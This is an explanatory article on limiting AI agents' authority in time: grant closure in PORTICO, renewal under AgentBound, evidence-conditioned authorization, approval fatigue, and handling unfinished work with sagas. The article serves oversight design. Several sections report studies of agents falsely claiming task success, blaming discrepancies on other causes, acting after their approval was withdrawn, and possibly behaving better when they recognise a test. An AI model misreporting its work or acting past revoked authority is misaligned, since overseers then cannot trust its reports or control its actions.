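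The amount of checking also depends on the service that receives the request. McGuinness's *Mission-Bound Authorization Capability Model* grades services from those that validate the token and ignore the mission to those that test every consequential request against the mission and their own current rules. AAuth assigns more of this checking to the person server, which evaluates each request it receives using the mission's description and the log of earlier requests. This evaluation might catch the fortieth identical adjustment, but only if the agent has to ask the person server before posting it.

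If the administrator revokes the mission after the fortieth entry, all forty stay in the ledger until somebody corrects them.

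## Can authority end when the task ends?

An agent's permissions normally all stay in force while its mission is active, including those it needed for only one step. Lingering authority is access granted for one subtask that remains usable after that subtask ends. It can build up even in a narrow, properly approved mission.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need at each step of a task. In its example, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two it doesn't need at each step, or six in total. Three of the six are early, because the agent hasn't reached the step that needs them, and three are left over from finished steps. Granting each permission only when the agent first needs it removes the early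 ones. Removing the leftover ones requires revoking each permission after its step.

The researchers then built 12 workflows of four to seven steps. The leftover count averaged 13 whether the agent received its permissions at the start or on demand, and zero when each permission expired with its step. The zero is an ideal result, because the simulation specified in advance which permission each step required, while a real system has to detect when a step has ended.

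### How PORTICO closes a grant

*Lingering Authority*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro, presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Before a run, someone writes a task contract that lists the access the agent starts with, the extra access it may request, the events that end that extra access, and the things it may never touch.

In the timeout example, the setting must be passed from a project's API file to its serialization file, which converts data into a form that programs can store or send. The contract lets the agent edit the API file and its test from the start. The agent may request permission to edit the serialization file and to read, but not edit, that file's test. The contract bars the agent from the project's packaging notes and from all network connections.

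To get extra access, the agent makes a request that selects a rule already in the contract; it cannot add a new one. If the rule applies, the monitor issues a handle, a reference that works only for one file and one kind of action. The handle appears among the agent's tools on its next turn, and the agent must present it to read or edit the file.

The agent starts the run with access to the API file, its test and the command that runs the test. It tries to read the packaging notes, but the monitor refuses because no rule allows this. It then requests the serialization file, and the monitor grants the request. On the next turn, the agent reads the file through one handle and edits it through another. The tests pass, so the monitor withdraws the grant, and the agent returns to its original access. When the agent tries an old handle, the monitor refuses the call as stale. It also refuses another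 attempt to read the packaging notes. The agent still has the serialization file's name in its conversation, but it can't open the file with the name alone.

The event that closes a grant must come from a source the agent doesn't control. PORTICO accepts a test result from a process that the monitor launched, a change of phase or subgoal recorded by the workflow software, or a revocation by an authenticated person. If the agent itself writes that the subgoal is complete, the monitor treats this as untrusted text and the grant stays open. A closed grant never reopens, so an agent that needs the same access again must get a new grant, which requires a fresh trusted event such as a new phase or a person's approval.

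### What the tests of PORTICO found

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the agent the same access at the same turns but never took it back. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file from a closed subtask, PORTICO blocked it in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten.

A stale-write audit used six scripted cases in which the agent wrote to a file with permission, then tried to write again through the old handle after the grant closed. PORTICO executed none of the six forbidden writes, and the other version executed them all. The results were the same in six further cases where a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, made the calls. Those cases covered file writes, changes to version-control data and network access.

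These clean results follow almost directly from the design, since a monitor that cancels handles should refuse them afterward. They confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often agents would try to reuse old access.

The effect of closure on task completion was less predictable. In one set of 14 tasks on real Python projects, both versions completed everything. In a supplementary set, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version without closure succeeded in all 42. PORTICO failed when a contract closed a grant too early or offered no trusted way to renew it, or when the agent didn't request a new one. These failures left work unfinished, but the agent stayed within its permitted scope in all 42 combinations.

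PORTICO also removes closed handles from the list of tools the agent sees, but the benefit is uncertain. Santos-Grueiro tested a broader list with the same checks on execution. In one group of tasks, the monitor blocked 84 forbidden attempts with the broader list and 67 with PORTICO's. In another group, it blocked 39 with the broader list and 48 with PORTICO's. No forbidden action succeeded with either list, so the protection came from the checks on execution.

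The tests were small and depended on contracts written in advance, and repeated runs of one case are not independent evidence. In the main runs, the same contract determined both what the monitor blocked and what counted as a violation, which favors PORTICO. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would write the same one. If a contract wrongly allows a file, the monitor allows it too. The guarantee covers only tool use that passes through the monitor, so it does not cover a script with its own network connection. A call may also still be running when its grant closes, a problem that Santos-Grueiro's *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) discusses.

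### Who decides that the work is done?

Coding tasks suit PORTICO because they often come with tests. For other work, somebody has to choose what counts as proof of completion. A poor choice can leave the agent with authority after the task ends or cut off its access before it finishes.

The agent's own report is the easiest proof to get that a task has ended. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested such reports from seven models on a live service that stores files at several sites. The agents had to copy a file to a named site or delete a file from every site. A separate program that the agents could not influence checked the files every three seconds for 30 seconds to see whether the agents had succeeded.

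Of 56 copying attempts, 33 met the deadline and 23 missed it. The agents reported 21 of the 23 misses as complete, although in a few of these the file did arrive late. In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had checked the service before reporting, so failure to check was not the main cause. Some agents saw nothing at the target and reported success anyway, and others mistook the start of a transfer for the file's arrival.

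The researchers also scored other kinds of evidence on the same attempts:

| Evidence of completion | Missed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors or alarms from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Another AI model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One check of the files when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

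A single check worked well for copies but passed 9 of the 16 unfinished deletions. Changes reach the service's sites at different times, so a single check can run before a change has reached all of them. The AI judge passed none of the unfinished deletions, but only because it accepted no deletions.

AI judges can also mistake failure for success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from eight model families. In some failures, the agent falsely claimed success, for example by telling an airline customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Five AI judges were poor at telling such cases from real successes because they took confident closing language as evidence. The best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks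 and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checking helps, though the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

Newer models still falsely claim success, at rates that vary widely with the setting. On robot-handling tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two systems based on Claude Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8%. On other robot tasks in *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex did so in 70.9%.

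If an agent's access ends when it reports that it has finished, a false report removes permissions it still needs, which disrupts the work but does not endanger the accounts. If the agent finishes without reporting it, the access stays open. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated physical environments and found that one model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report only four times. Since a false report only removes access, an operator could let a report end an agent's access without accepting it as proof that the work is done. PORTICO is stricter and does not use such reports at all.

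A passed test is better evidence, but only of what the test checks. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes formal mathematical proofs. Its proof checker catches unfinished proofs but does not reject axioms (statements assumed without proof) that the agent adds outside the target statement. A proof could therefore pass while relying on an unproved statement. The file-copying test has a similar gap because it compares the sizes of the copy and the original, not their contents.

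Tests are weaker still when the agent writes them. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), agents had to write their own acceptance checks. Of 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something other than its own work. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes leaving the decision to a check that the agent cannot alter, but says someone must still measure how often the check accepts bad work. PORTICO's timeout contract only partly follows this principle, because the agent can edit the API test but not the serialization test.

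A person can judge matters that are hard to test, such as whether an accounting adjustment makes sense, but their sign-off is only as reliable as the evidence they check. Under AAuth, a mission ends when the user accepts the agent's summary. If the summary claims a refund that never happened and the user doesn't check the database, the user approves the agent's mistake. People who tire of approval prompts may also tire of completion prompts. It may also be unclear who should sign off. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that found ownership of agents' access was fragmented. None of these experiments measured how often people sign off on unfinished work.

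For tasks with a checkable result, the strongest evidence favors having an independent program check for completion by a deadline. Orzechowski and colleagues ran 112 more copying attempts, slowing the transfer in half of them, and counted a completion only if their program confirmed it. The program confirmed 109 completions, none of which later observations contradicted, and marked the other three attempts as unverified. In 82 of the 109, the first attempt had failed and the task succeeded only after a longer wait or another try by the agent. An agent that loses access after its first try cannot repair its work, so access has to last until the check has passed. However, checking that a file has arrived is much easier than checking that accounts are correct.

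### Tasks with no natural end

Some tasks, such as watching a ledger for duplicate payments, have no natural end. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behavior depends on information and permissions kept from earlier sessions. The 435 works it classifies focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve this information and these permissions than on how they give them up.

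An agent is not entitled to keep its authority just because it is still running. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a scheduled agent may run after policies have changed or assumptions have expired, or may affect people its work did not affect before. But usually no user is present to approve each run, so the agent relies on stored approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* documents the risk that such consent is outdated.

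Parts of an open-ended job can end. The ledger agent needs read access continuously, but it needs write access only when it corrects a duplicate. The company could open a ticket for each duplicate, grant write access for that correction, and withdraw that access when the ticket closes, much as PORTICO does with subtasks. Only the read access would then have no event to end it, so it would need an end date or a person to revoke it.

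### Forgotten agents

Many agents remain long past their intended use and keep their permissions and credentials, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that calls this "retirement debt". Only 21% of respondents to its survey said their organization had a formal process for decommissioning agents, SecurityBrief UK reports.

This is weak evidence about the size of the problem. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, the vendor Token Security commissioned the survey, which collected online answers from 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Respondents described their organizations' practices, but nobody inspected their systems for live credentials, so the answers can't show how many forgotten agents exist or how long they keep their access. They do suggest that most of these organizations have no regular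 procedure for noticing forgotten agents.

### Why closure still needs a clock

Authority can end with a task only if a person or system notices that the task has ended. If the agent never reports, the test never passes or the responsible employee leaves, the event that would end the authority may never happen. In PORTICO's timeout example, the contract ends extra access when tests pass, a subgoal is complete or a phase ends, but it sets no time limit. An agent stuck on a failing test could keep access to the serialization file for as long as the phase lasts.

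A time limit covers these cases because it doesn't depend on evidence about the work. Authority should end when a trusted event closes the grant or when the time limit expires, whichever comes first. If the closing event never happens, authority still ends when the time limit expires.

*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) combines the two kinds of limit. Before passing on a call to a protected inventory tool, the system checks that the call falls within the agent's task and that the agent holds a current lease on the assignment. An agent that stops renewing its lease loses access even if nobody has marked the task as finished.

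Closure also makes the end date easier to choose, because the date no longer has to match the expected finish. The approver of the invoice mission can set a date late enough for the slowest plausible reconciliation, and the extra time exposes the accounts only if closure fails.

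## What should be checked before authority is renewed?

If an agent's time runs out before it finishes its work, a person or a system has to decide whether to give it more. Under automatic renewal, the agent gets more time as long as its credentials are valid. Revalidation also checks that the reasons for the original grant still hold. In the invoice case, that means checking that the company still wants the reconciliation, that the agent still runs on the model and tools the approver had in mind, and that no change in the accounts has made the permissions unsafe.

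A token refresh in McGuinness's OAuth draft checks only that the mission is still active, not whether anyone still needs the work or whether the agent has changed since October.

The end of the mission is a better time for revalidation. The end date is fixed at approval, so an agent with invoices left on 31 December needs a new mission, and a person has to look at the permissions again. But if the user approves an identical copy without reading it, the effect is the same as automatic renewal.

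### AgentBound's two levels

A person can't sensibly approve every run of an agent that checks a ledger each night. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) separates the owner's long-term approval from the authority the agent uses in each run. The paper's system, AgentBound, sits between an agent and the services it acts on.

The owner first signs a standing delegation, which identifies the agent and sets its maximum permissions, schedule and a hard expiry date. The agent can't use this delegation to act. At the start of each cycle, the system derives a task delegation from it, with narrower permissions and its own short time limit.

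Before it creates the task delegation, the system fetches the latest version of the owner's "constitution", a signed set of rules for the agent's behavior, and records which version applies. If the owner tightens the rules on Tuesday afternoon, the new rules apply to Tuesday night's run, and the owner doesn't have to approve the agent again. For a nightly agent with a 90-day standing delegation, one approval covers 90 cycles.

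Even under a new task delegation, AgentBound checks each action against the delegation, the constitution and a description of the action's effects at the target site, including whether anyone can reverse it. It then applies the most restrictive verdict. In one example, when an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign, its delegation permits the launch but the constitution requires review, so the campaign waits for a person's approval.

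This keeps the rules current but doesn't check whether the agent should still be running. If the owner forgets about the nightly job, it will continue under up-to-date rules until the hard expiry date. The standing delegation identifies the agent, but Kaul and colleagues don't list the model or prompt among its contents, so an agent that kept its identity but was given a new model could presumably start its next cycle as usual. Mistakes in the constitution also spread automatically, so if an owner accidentally deletes a review requirement, the next run won't require that review, although the agent still can't exceed the standing delegation. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results.

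### Authority that depends on evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes an agent's authority depend on current evidence about the agent and its surroundings. The evidence might come from a test of the model, a security monitor or a person's review. An item of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

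where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and the conditions it works in. Valid evidence is genuine and unexpired. Applicable evidence describes the present situation.

If an operator replaces a trading agent's model after the agent passes its tests, the test report is still genuine, but it describes a different system. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed. For example, tests based on calm markets don't cover a crash.

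The system determines which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as that the agent can trade safely on its own. A policy then translates those claims into permissions, which can never exceed a limit that the person or organization the agent acts for set in advance.

The agent need not be shut down when it loses supporting evidence. It might lose the right to place orders but keep the right to analyze and recommend, or keep trading with a lower limit. It can regain authority when its earlier evidence applies again or when new evidence fills the gap. Shajari wants the evidence for increasing authority to come from, or at least be supported by, sources the agent doesn't control. The agent may ask for more authority but doesn't judge whether the evidence is good enough. Raising the ceiling on its authority requires a separate decision by whoever is authorized to set that ceiling. Shajari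 also suggests that authority should shrink faster than it grows, and warns that success in practice trading is weak evidence of how an agent would handle live problems such as a lack of buyers or a broker's failure.

Queued actions need to be checked too. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and queues it, and the agent's trading limit then shrinks, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system refuses it because it was approved under version 41. This can stop an action sooner than token expiry would, but only if the last system before the broker checks the version number.

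Shajari tested the design in software built on an open-source trading project, with a simulated broker and a suite of 48 tests. In the main scenario, the ceiling was $30,000 and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market moved into conditions the evidence didn't cover, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to normal.

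In another test, a more risk-tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live after the same loss of evidence, with a $5,000 limit. Changing a dashboard's color theme did not affect the agent's authority. When the agent tried to place an order using an approval issued before its authority shrank, the software refused the order before it reached the broker.

These scripted tests check whether the code follows its design, but they don't show that it would prevent bad trades. Shajari listed in advance which evidence depended on which conditions, so the tests don't show what would happen if a dependency were missing from the list. They cover recovery to an earlier level of authority but not gradual growth from a low starting point. Shajari also concedes that an agent able to recognize a test might behave better during it than in real use, and the model doesn't account for this.

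### Changes that should force a new approval

A renewal date is too late for some checks. If an operator replaces an agent's model one hour into a four-hour lease, the new model has three hours of authority that the approver granted with another model in mind. Four kinds of change should prompt a fresh approval as soon as they happen:

| Change | Why the earlier approval may not cover it |
|---|---|
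| New tool | The agent can now affect a system the approver never considered |
| New model or prompt | Earlier tests may describe an agent that behaves differently |
| New sub-agent | More software, perhaps with its own memory and credentials, now shares the authority |
| Changed transaction | The approver agreed to a different amount, recipient or account |

New tools may be the most common of these. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and notes that agents increasingly discover tools as they work. A safe default is to refuse any consequential action that isn't listed in the agent's permissions. Shajari's prototype refused when the agent tried to trade a type of derivative that wasn't listed.

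To catch transactions that change after approval, Shajari proposes a cryptographic fingerprint of the action, its target and its details. The system would compute it at approval and again just before execution, and refuse the action if the two differ. If the invoice agent got approval for a $450 journal entry and then changed it to $480, the entry would need a new approval even though both amounts are below the $500 ceiling. The prototype doesn't include this check.

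Prompts and models are harder because some agents revise their own instructions, memory and skills as they work. Shajari checks whether a revision affects anything the evidence depends on, since a person could not realistically approve every revision. If it does, the operator can reduce the agent's authority until somebody retests it, or keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. The agent can keep all its permissions if the original tests explicitly covered that kind of revision.

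Circumstances can also change while the agent and its task stay the same. Shajari cites an example from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance. A purchasing agent gets approval for a series of purchases, the user's spending limit later drops, and the agent keeps buying under the old approval. OWASP recommends reauthorizing each action and limiting permissions by task and time.

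### How closely do people look?

A renewal is useful only if the person approving it pays attention. The evidence on this comes from related decisions, mainly approvals of individual actions, and none of it measures renewals.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

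Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

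That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason shows that users were checking what the agent was allowed to do. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more of their input.

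Renewal matters most for long runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, well within the life of a five-minute token. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. But a mission can include many turns, and these figures come from interactive sessions with a user at hand. They are therefore little evidence about agents that run unattended for days, which most need revalidation.

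A later Anthropic study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. Users in the study approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

To test attention, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

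Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and prefers the automated check to constant prompts, but points out that it would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

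People are also willing to give standing permission to use their data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how 205 people recruited online responded when a simulated assistant asked to use their data in various situations. About 95% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once, although many were more cautious in some situations, according to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*. Fewer allowed it when the assistant made mistakes.

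The researchers used these answers to build an assistant that predicts a user's decisions. It was right 66.9% of the time without any history, and one to four earlier answers improved its accuracy by 10.8%, which still left roughly one prediction in four wrong. An assistant used for renewals would also learn from past approvals, so if a person had approved every renewal without reading it, the assistant would learn to predict approval every time.

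### Forty agents, 240 reviews a day

Suppose a company runs 40 agents around the clock and a person must renew each agent's authority every four hours. Each agent needs six renewals a day, so the company must do 240 reviews a day. At two minutes each, the reviews take eight hours.

One person can't cover these requests, even if they add up to only one full-time job, because they arrive day and night. If they come evenly, 80 arrive during an eight-hour working day and 160 arrive outside it. The company needs reviewers on duty at night, or its agents will lose their authority then.

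Frequent renewal could also become a formality. At ten requests an hour, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth after five hours. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen that many prompts caught about one dangerous command in twenty. Renewals may hold people's attention better than commands during a coding session, but the company would be unwise to rely on that. A busy reviewer could save time by spending ten seconds on each request, finishing all 240 reviews in 40 minutes.

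One reply is to review by risk. The company could reserve frequent reviews for agents that can move money or change important systems:

| Schedule for 40 agents | Reviews a day | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All agents every four hours | 240 | 8 hours |
| All agents once a day | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Five high-risk agents every four hours, the other 35 once a week | 35 on average | 1 hour 10 minutes |

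Under the last schedule, the five riskiest agents get as much attention as under the first, for about a seventh of the total work. This depends on somebody classifying the agents correctly and moving an agent to the high-risk group when it gains a dangerous permission. A mistake could leave a risky agent unreviewed for a week, so new tools and the other changes listed above should trigger a review regardless of the schedule. Somebody still needs to review the high-risk agents at night.

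The company could also use software to compare the current model, tools and permissions with the approved ones and show reviewers only what has changed. A reviewer then wouldn't have to find one new tool in a page of familiar permissions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which gives some indirect support for changing what people see. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't prove that they were looking for risks.

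A summary of changes can hide gradual growth if reviewers compare each renewal only with the last. If a reviewer raises the invoice agent's $500 limit by 10% at each of seven renewals, the limit reaches about $974, though no single increase looks large. Comparing each request with the original approval would make it obvious that the limit had nearly doubled.

A lack of changes can also be a warning sign. The invoice agent may have the same model, tools and permissions as before because it finished the reconciliation weeks ago. The reviewer therefore also has to check whether anyone still needs the work, which the comparison can't show.

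Both approaches reduce the number of decisions or the amount to read, which should help, but neither Anthropic nor the data-sharing researchers tested them on renewals. A company could test this itself by occasionally sending reviewers a renewal request with a known fault, such as an unexplained new tool, and recording whether they notice it. If reviewers miss most of the faults, more frequent renewals won't make the agents much safer.

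The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a renewal request. Treating silence as consent would restore automatic renewal, so letting the authority lapse is safer. But with four-hour renewals and only a day shift, every agent would lose its authority within four hours of the last reviewer going home, even in the middle of a task.

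## What happens to unfinished work when authority runs out?

The invoice agent's authority expires at midnight on 31 December, when it has posted 60 of its 100 journal entries. It has sent the 61st but hasn't received a reply, and it hasn't started the other 39. It can no longer post entries or read the ledger to check whether the 61st went through.

An operator can plan for this moment in five ways:

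| Response | Authority the agent needs after the deadline | Safest when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | None | The agent may be compromised, or each finished step stands on its own |
| Finish the current step | Enough for one action | Half a step would do damage |
| Wind down | Reading, canceling and reporting | The agent has sent requests whose results it doesn't know |
| Reverse the work | Writing reversals | Partial work is worse than none, and every step has a tested reversal |
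| Leave it for a person | None | The next move needs judgment or would be irreversible |

Finishing, winding down and reversing all need authority that the agent loses at midnight, so the operator has to arrange that authority beforehand. The operator can also combine these responses. A sensible plan for the invoice agent is to start no new entries, find out what happened to the 61st and leave the other 39 for a person.

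### When is it safe just to stop?

Stopping at once is right if the operator suspects the agent, because any further action could add to the damage. It is also harmless when the agent is only reading data. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing networked software services, lets diagnostic work stop without reversing anything. The invoice agent can stop between entries with little harm because each entry adjusts a different invoice. But if it were moving money between two accounts in two entries, stopping after the first would leave the money missing from both.

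*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping with carrying on. It simulated interrupted business tasks, such as a half-finished batch of records, in 37 versions that differed in what had really happened at the remote service. A policy of stopping at once could certify safe completion in only 2 of the 37. Four policies that could check, wait, retry or reverse each certified 28. Two of the four followed fixed rules and completed as many tasks as one that planned up to six steps ahead.

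None of the policies introduced a new violation, because the same safety check screened every action, so the result doesn't mean that stopping caused damage. Stopping did leave work undone or unconfirmed. Nine tasks reached their goal by the deadline, but the policy could certify only two of them. The researchers also wrote the cases themselves and gave the active policies a list of every way the services might behave, which a real agent wouldn't have.

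Uncrewed aircraft show more clearly that stopping can be dangerous. When an aircraft loses the radio link to its remote pilot, shutting down the engine could drop it on whatever is below, so operators program a lost-link procedure before takeoff. Typically, the aircraft circles for a while in case the link returns, then flies to a chosen point and lands. An automated car that pulls over instead of stopping in its lane does so for the same reason.

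The comparison with aircraft applies only to some agents, because most software can safely stop where it is. It does apply to an agent that has taken a payment system offline for maintenance, which should bring the system back before it stops. The useful part of the lost-link procedure is that people choose it in advance and leave the aircraft little to decide.

### Actions that take effect after the deadline

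Finishing the current step can be complicated, because a step may begin before the deadline and end after it. Suppose the 61st entry reaches the accounting system at 23:59:59.8. The token is still valid, so the system accepts the entry and queues it. It writes the entry to the ledger at 00:00:00.6, after the mission has ended.

Whether the entry is authorized depends on when the rules require authority to be checked. If they require the check when the request is accepted, the entry is legitimate. If they require it when the change becomes permanent, the accounting system has to refuse the entry. Zhu and colleagues include a case in which the service skips the required later check, and they count the resulting change as a violation. The agent's software can't prevent this by itself, because it can't recall a request the service has already accepted unless the service offers a way to cancel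 it.

In *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, a revocation blocks a request for some services only if it comes before the system records the request as submitted. A later revocation blocks further requests but doesn't cancel the one already sent.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, puts the check on whether authority is still valid in the same indivisible operation as the write. If the authority has a fixed end date, the system can simply compare that date with the clock as it writes the entry. Revocation is harder when a different system records the approval. In that case, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact change, and the receiving service uses it up as it writes. The race that Bucci and colleagues call unavoidable therefore arises only when the check and the write are separate steps.

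Santos-Grueiro tested this on bug-fixing tasks in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. In twelve runs, the owner withdrew approval for a release to the live system without telling the agent. A service that checked only the code version published all twelve releases, while a protected service published none. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agent published to a test environment, which it had separate permission to use. The instructions named that fallback, so the agent didn't have to find a safe alternative itself.

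An agent can also avoid the race by not starting a step that it can't finish in time. To do this, it needs to know the mission's end date and be warned if somebody brings it forward. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on 18 other tasks, timely notice of a change prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by three of five models, and fewer by the other two. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

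### Checkpoints, repeatable operations and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress. The invoice agent's checkpoint would list the 60 posted entries, the 61st as uncertain and the 39 it never started. A person must be able to read this record after the agent's access ends. Recovery software often uses such records to resume work automatically. *Rebooting Microreboot*, for example, describes a system that replays its journal after a crash to complete or reverse the interrupted work. An operator has to block that kind of restart once the mission is over.

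Repeatable operations have the same effect whether they run once or several times. Setting a balance to $900 is repeatable, but adding $450 to it isn't. Posting a journal entry adds to a balance, so the accounting system needs a way to detect duplicates. The agent can attach a unique key to each entry, and the system won't post a second entry with the same key.

These keys can expire too. If the accounting system stores them for 24 hours and a person picks up the work on Monday 4 January, resending the 61st entry could post it twice. Checking the ledger first helps, but a missing entry may still be in a queue. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't allow a missing entry to be resent until the evidence rules out that the first attempt succeeded or could still arrive.

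Compensation means taking a further step to make up for an earlier one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed it for database jobs that run for hours or days. They split a long job, which they call a saga, into smaller transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each of which either happens completely or not at all. Each step that might need reversing has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences. Either the whole job runs,

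T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or it stops after some step *j* and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For the invoice agent, *j* is 60, and the second sequence would add 60 reversing entries. Compensation adjusts the current data instead of restoring the old data. For example, to cancel an airline seat, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the earlier number would erase bookings other people have made since.

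A system can also undo only part of a saga. If it has a checkpoint after T₂ and crashes during T₄, it abandons T₄, runs C₃ and resumes from the checkpoint. Some jobs never need reversing. Garcia-Molina and Salem contrast a purchase order, which leaves records that somebody must correct if it fails, with a job that pays interest on many accounts, where a failure on one account doesn't affect the others. The invoice entries are more like the interest payments, so reversing 60 good entries because 40 are missing would waste work.

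Compensation can also fail. If the reversing code has a bug, the job can neither finish nor be undone, and the paper's remedies are to run a second version of the code or have a programmer fix it. Some actions, such as firing a missile, can't be reversed. Tallam's architecture therefore classifies actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group.

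Who works out the reversal also matters. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the SagaLLM system relies on a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, and the model may invent either. Garcia-Molina and Salem's system records the compensating step when the original step ends, so it doesn't have to be guessed later.

Sagas assume that the system is allowed to run a compensation whenever it needs one, but an agent loses that permission when its authority expires. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, treats any compensation as a separate operation with its own authorization. At two calls a second, 60 reversals take 30 seconds, so the invoice agent would have to begin by 23:59:30 to finish before its authority expires. Another agent could do the reversals. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS in which an undo agent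 keeps a list of executed actions and reverts them. If the undo agent had its own authority, it could still act after the first agent's authority expired.

### A separate grant for winding down

The invoice agent needs to settle the 61st entry, but it doesn't need to reverse anything. A wind-down grant, a small second permission for this purpose, would let the agent read the entries it had posted, cancel any still in the queue and send a report, but not post or reverse anything.

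An ended mission yields no tokens, so the user would have to approve a second mission on 15 October. It would have only the three wind-down permissions and would end fifteen minutes after the first one ends.

Giving the agent fifteen more minutes to read and cancel entries looks like extending the mission under another name. The approver agreed to an end on 31 December, and the agent would still have access to the accounts on 1 January. An operator who can add fifteen minutes can also add a day. Reading and canceling can also do harm. At two calls a second, an agent could read 1,800 records in fifteen minutes, and canceling a valid entry changes the accounts just as posting a false one does.

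Several limits would address most of these concerns. The approver should see the wind-down permissions and their end time with the rest of the mission, and nobody should be able to renew them. The permissions should cover only this mission's entries, exclude sub-agents and end as soon as the agent reports. Revoking the mission should end them too, because a user who has caught the agent posting false entries won't want it to choose which entries to cancel.

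For planned endings, a stricter version that adds no time is the better design. With separate time limits, as in Tallam's architecture, an operator could end the permission to post at 23:45 and the permissions to read and cancel at midnight. The agent would lose fifteen minutes of posting, but it would wind down within the term the user approved.

If a new agent takes over, it shouldn't inherit the old one's permissions. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test in which the first agent's authority has been revoked but a commitment that agent made is still outstanding. To pass, the system must refuse the new agent until that agent has been given new authority, and must keep the commitment visible.

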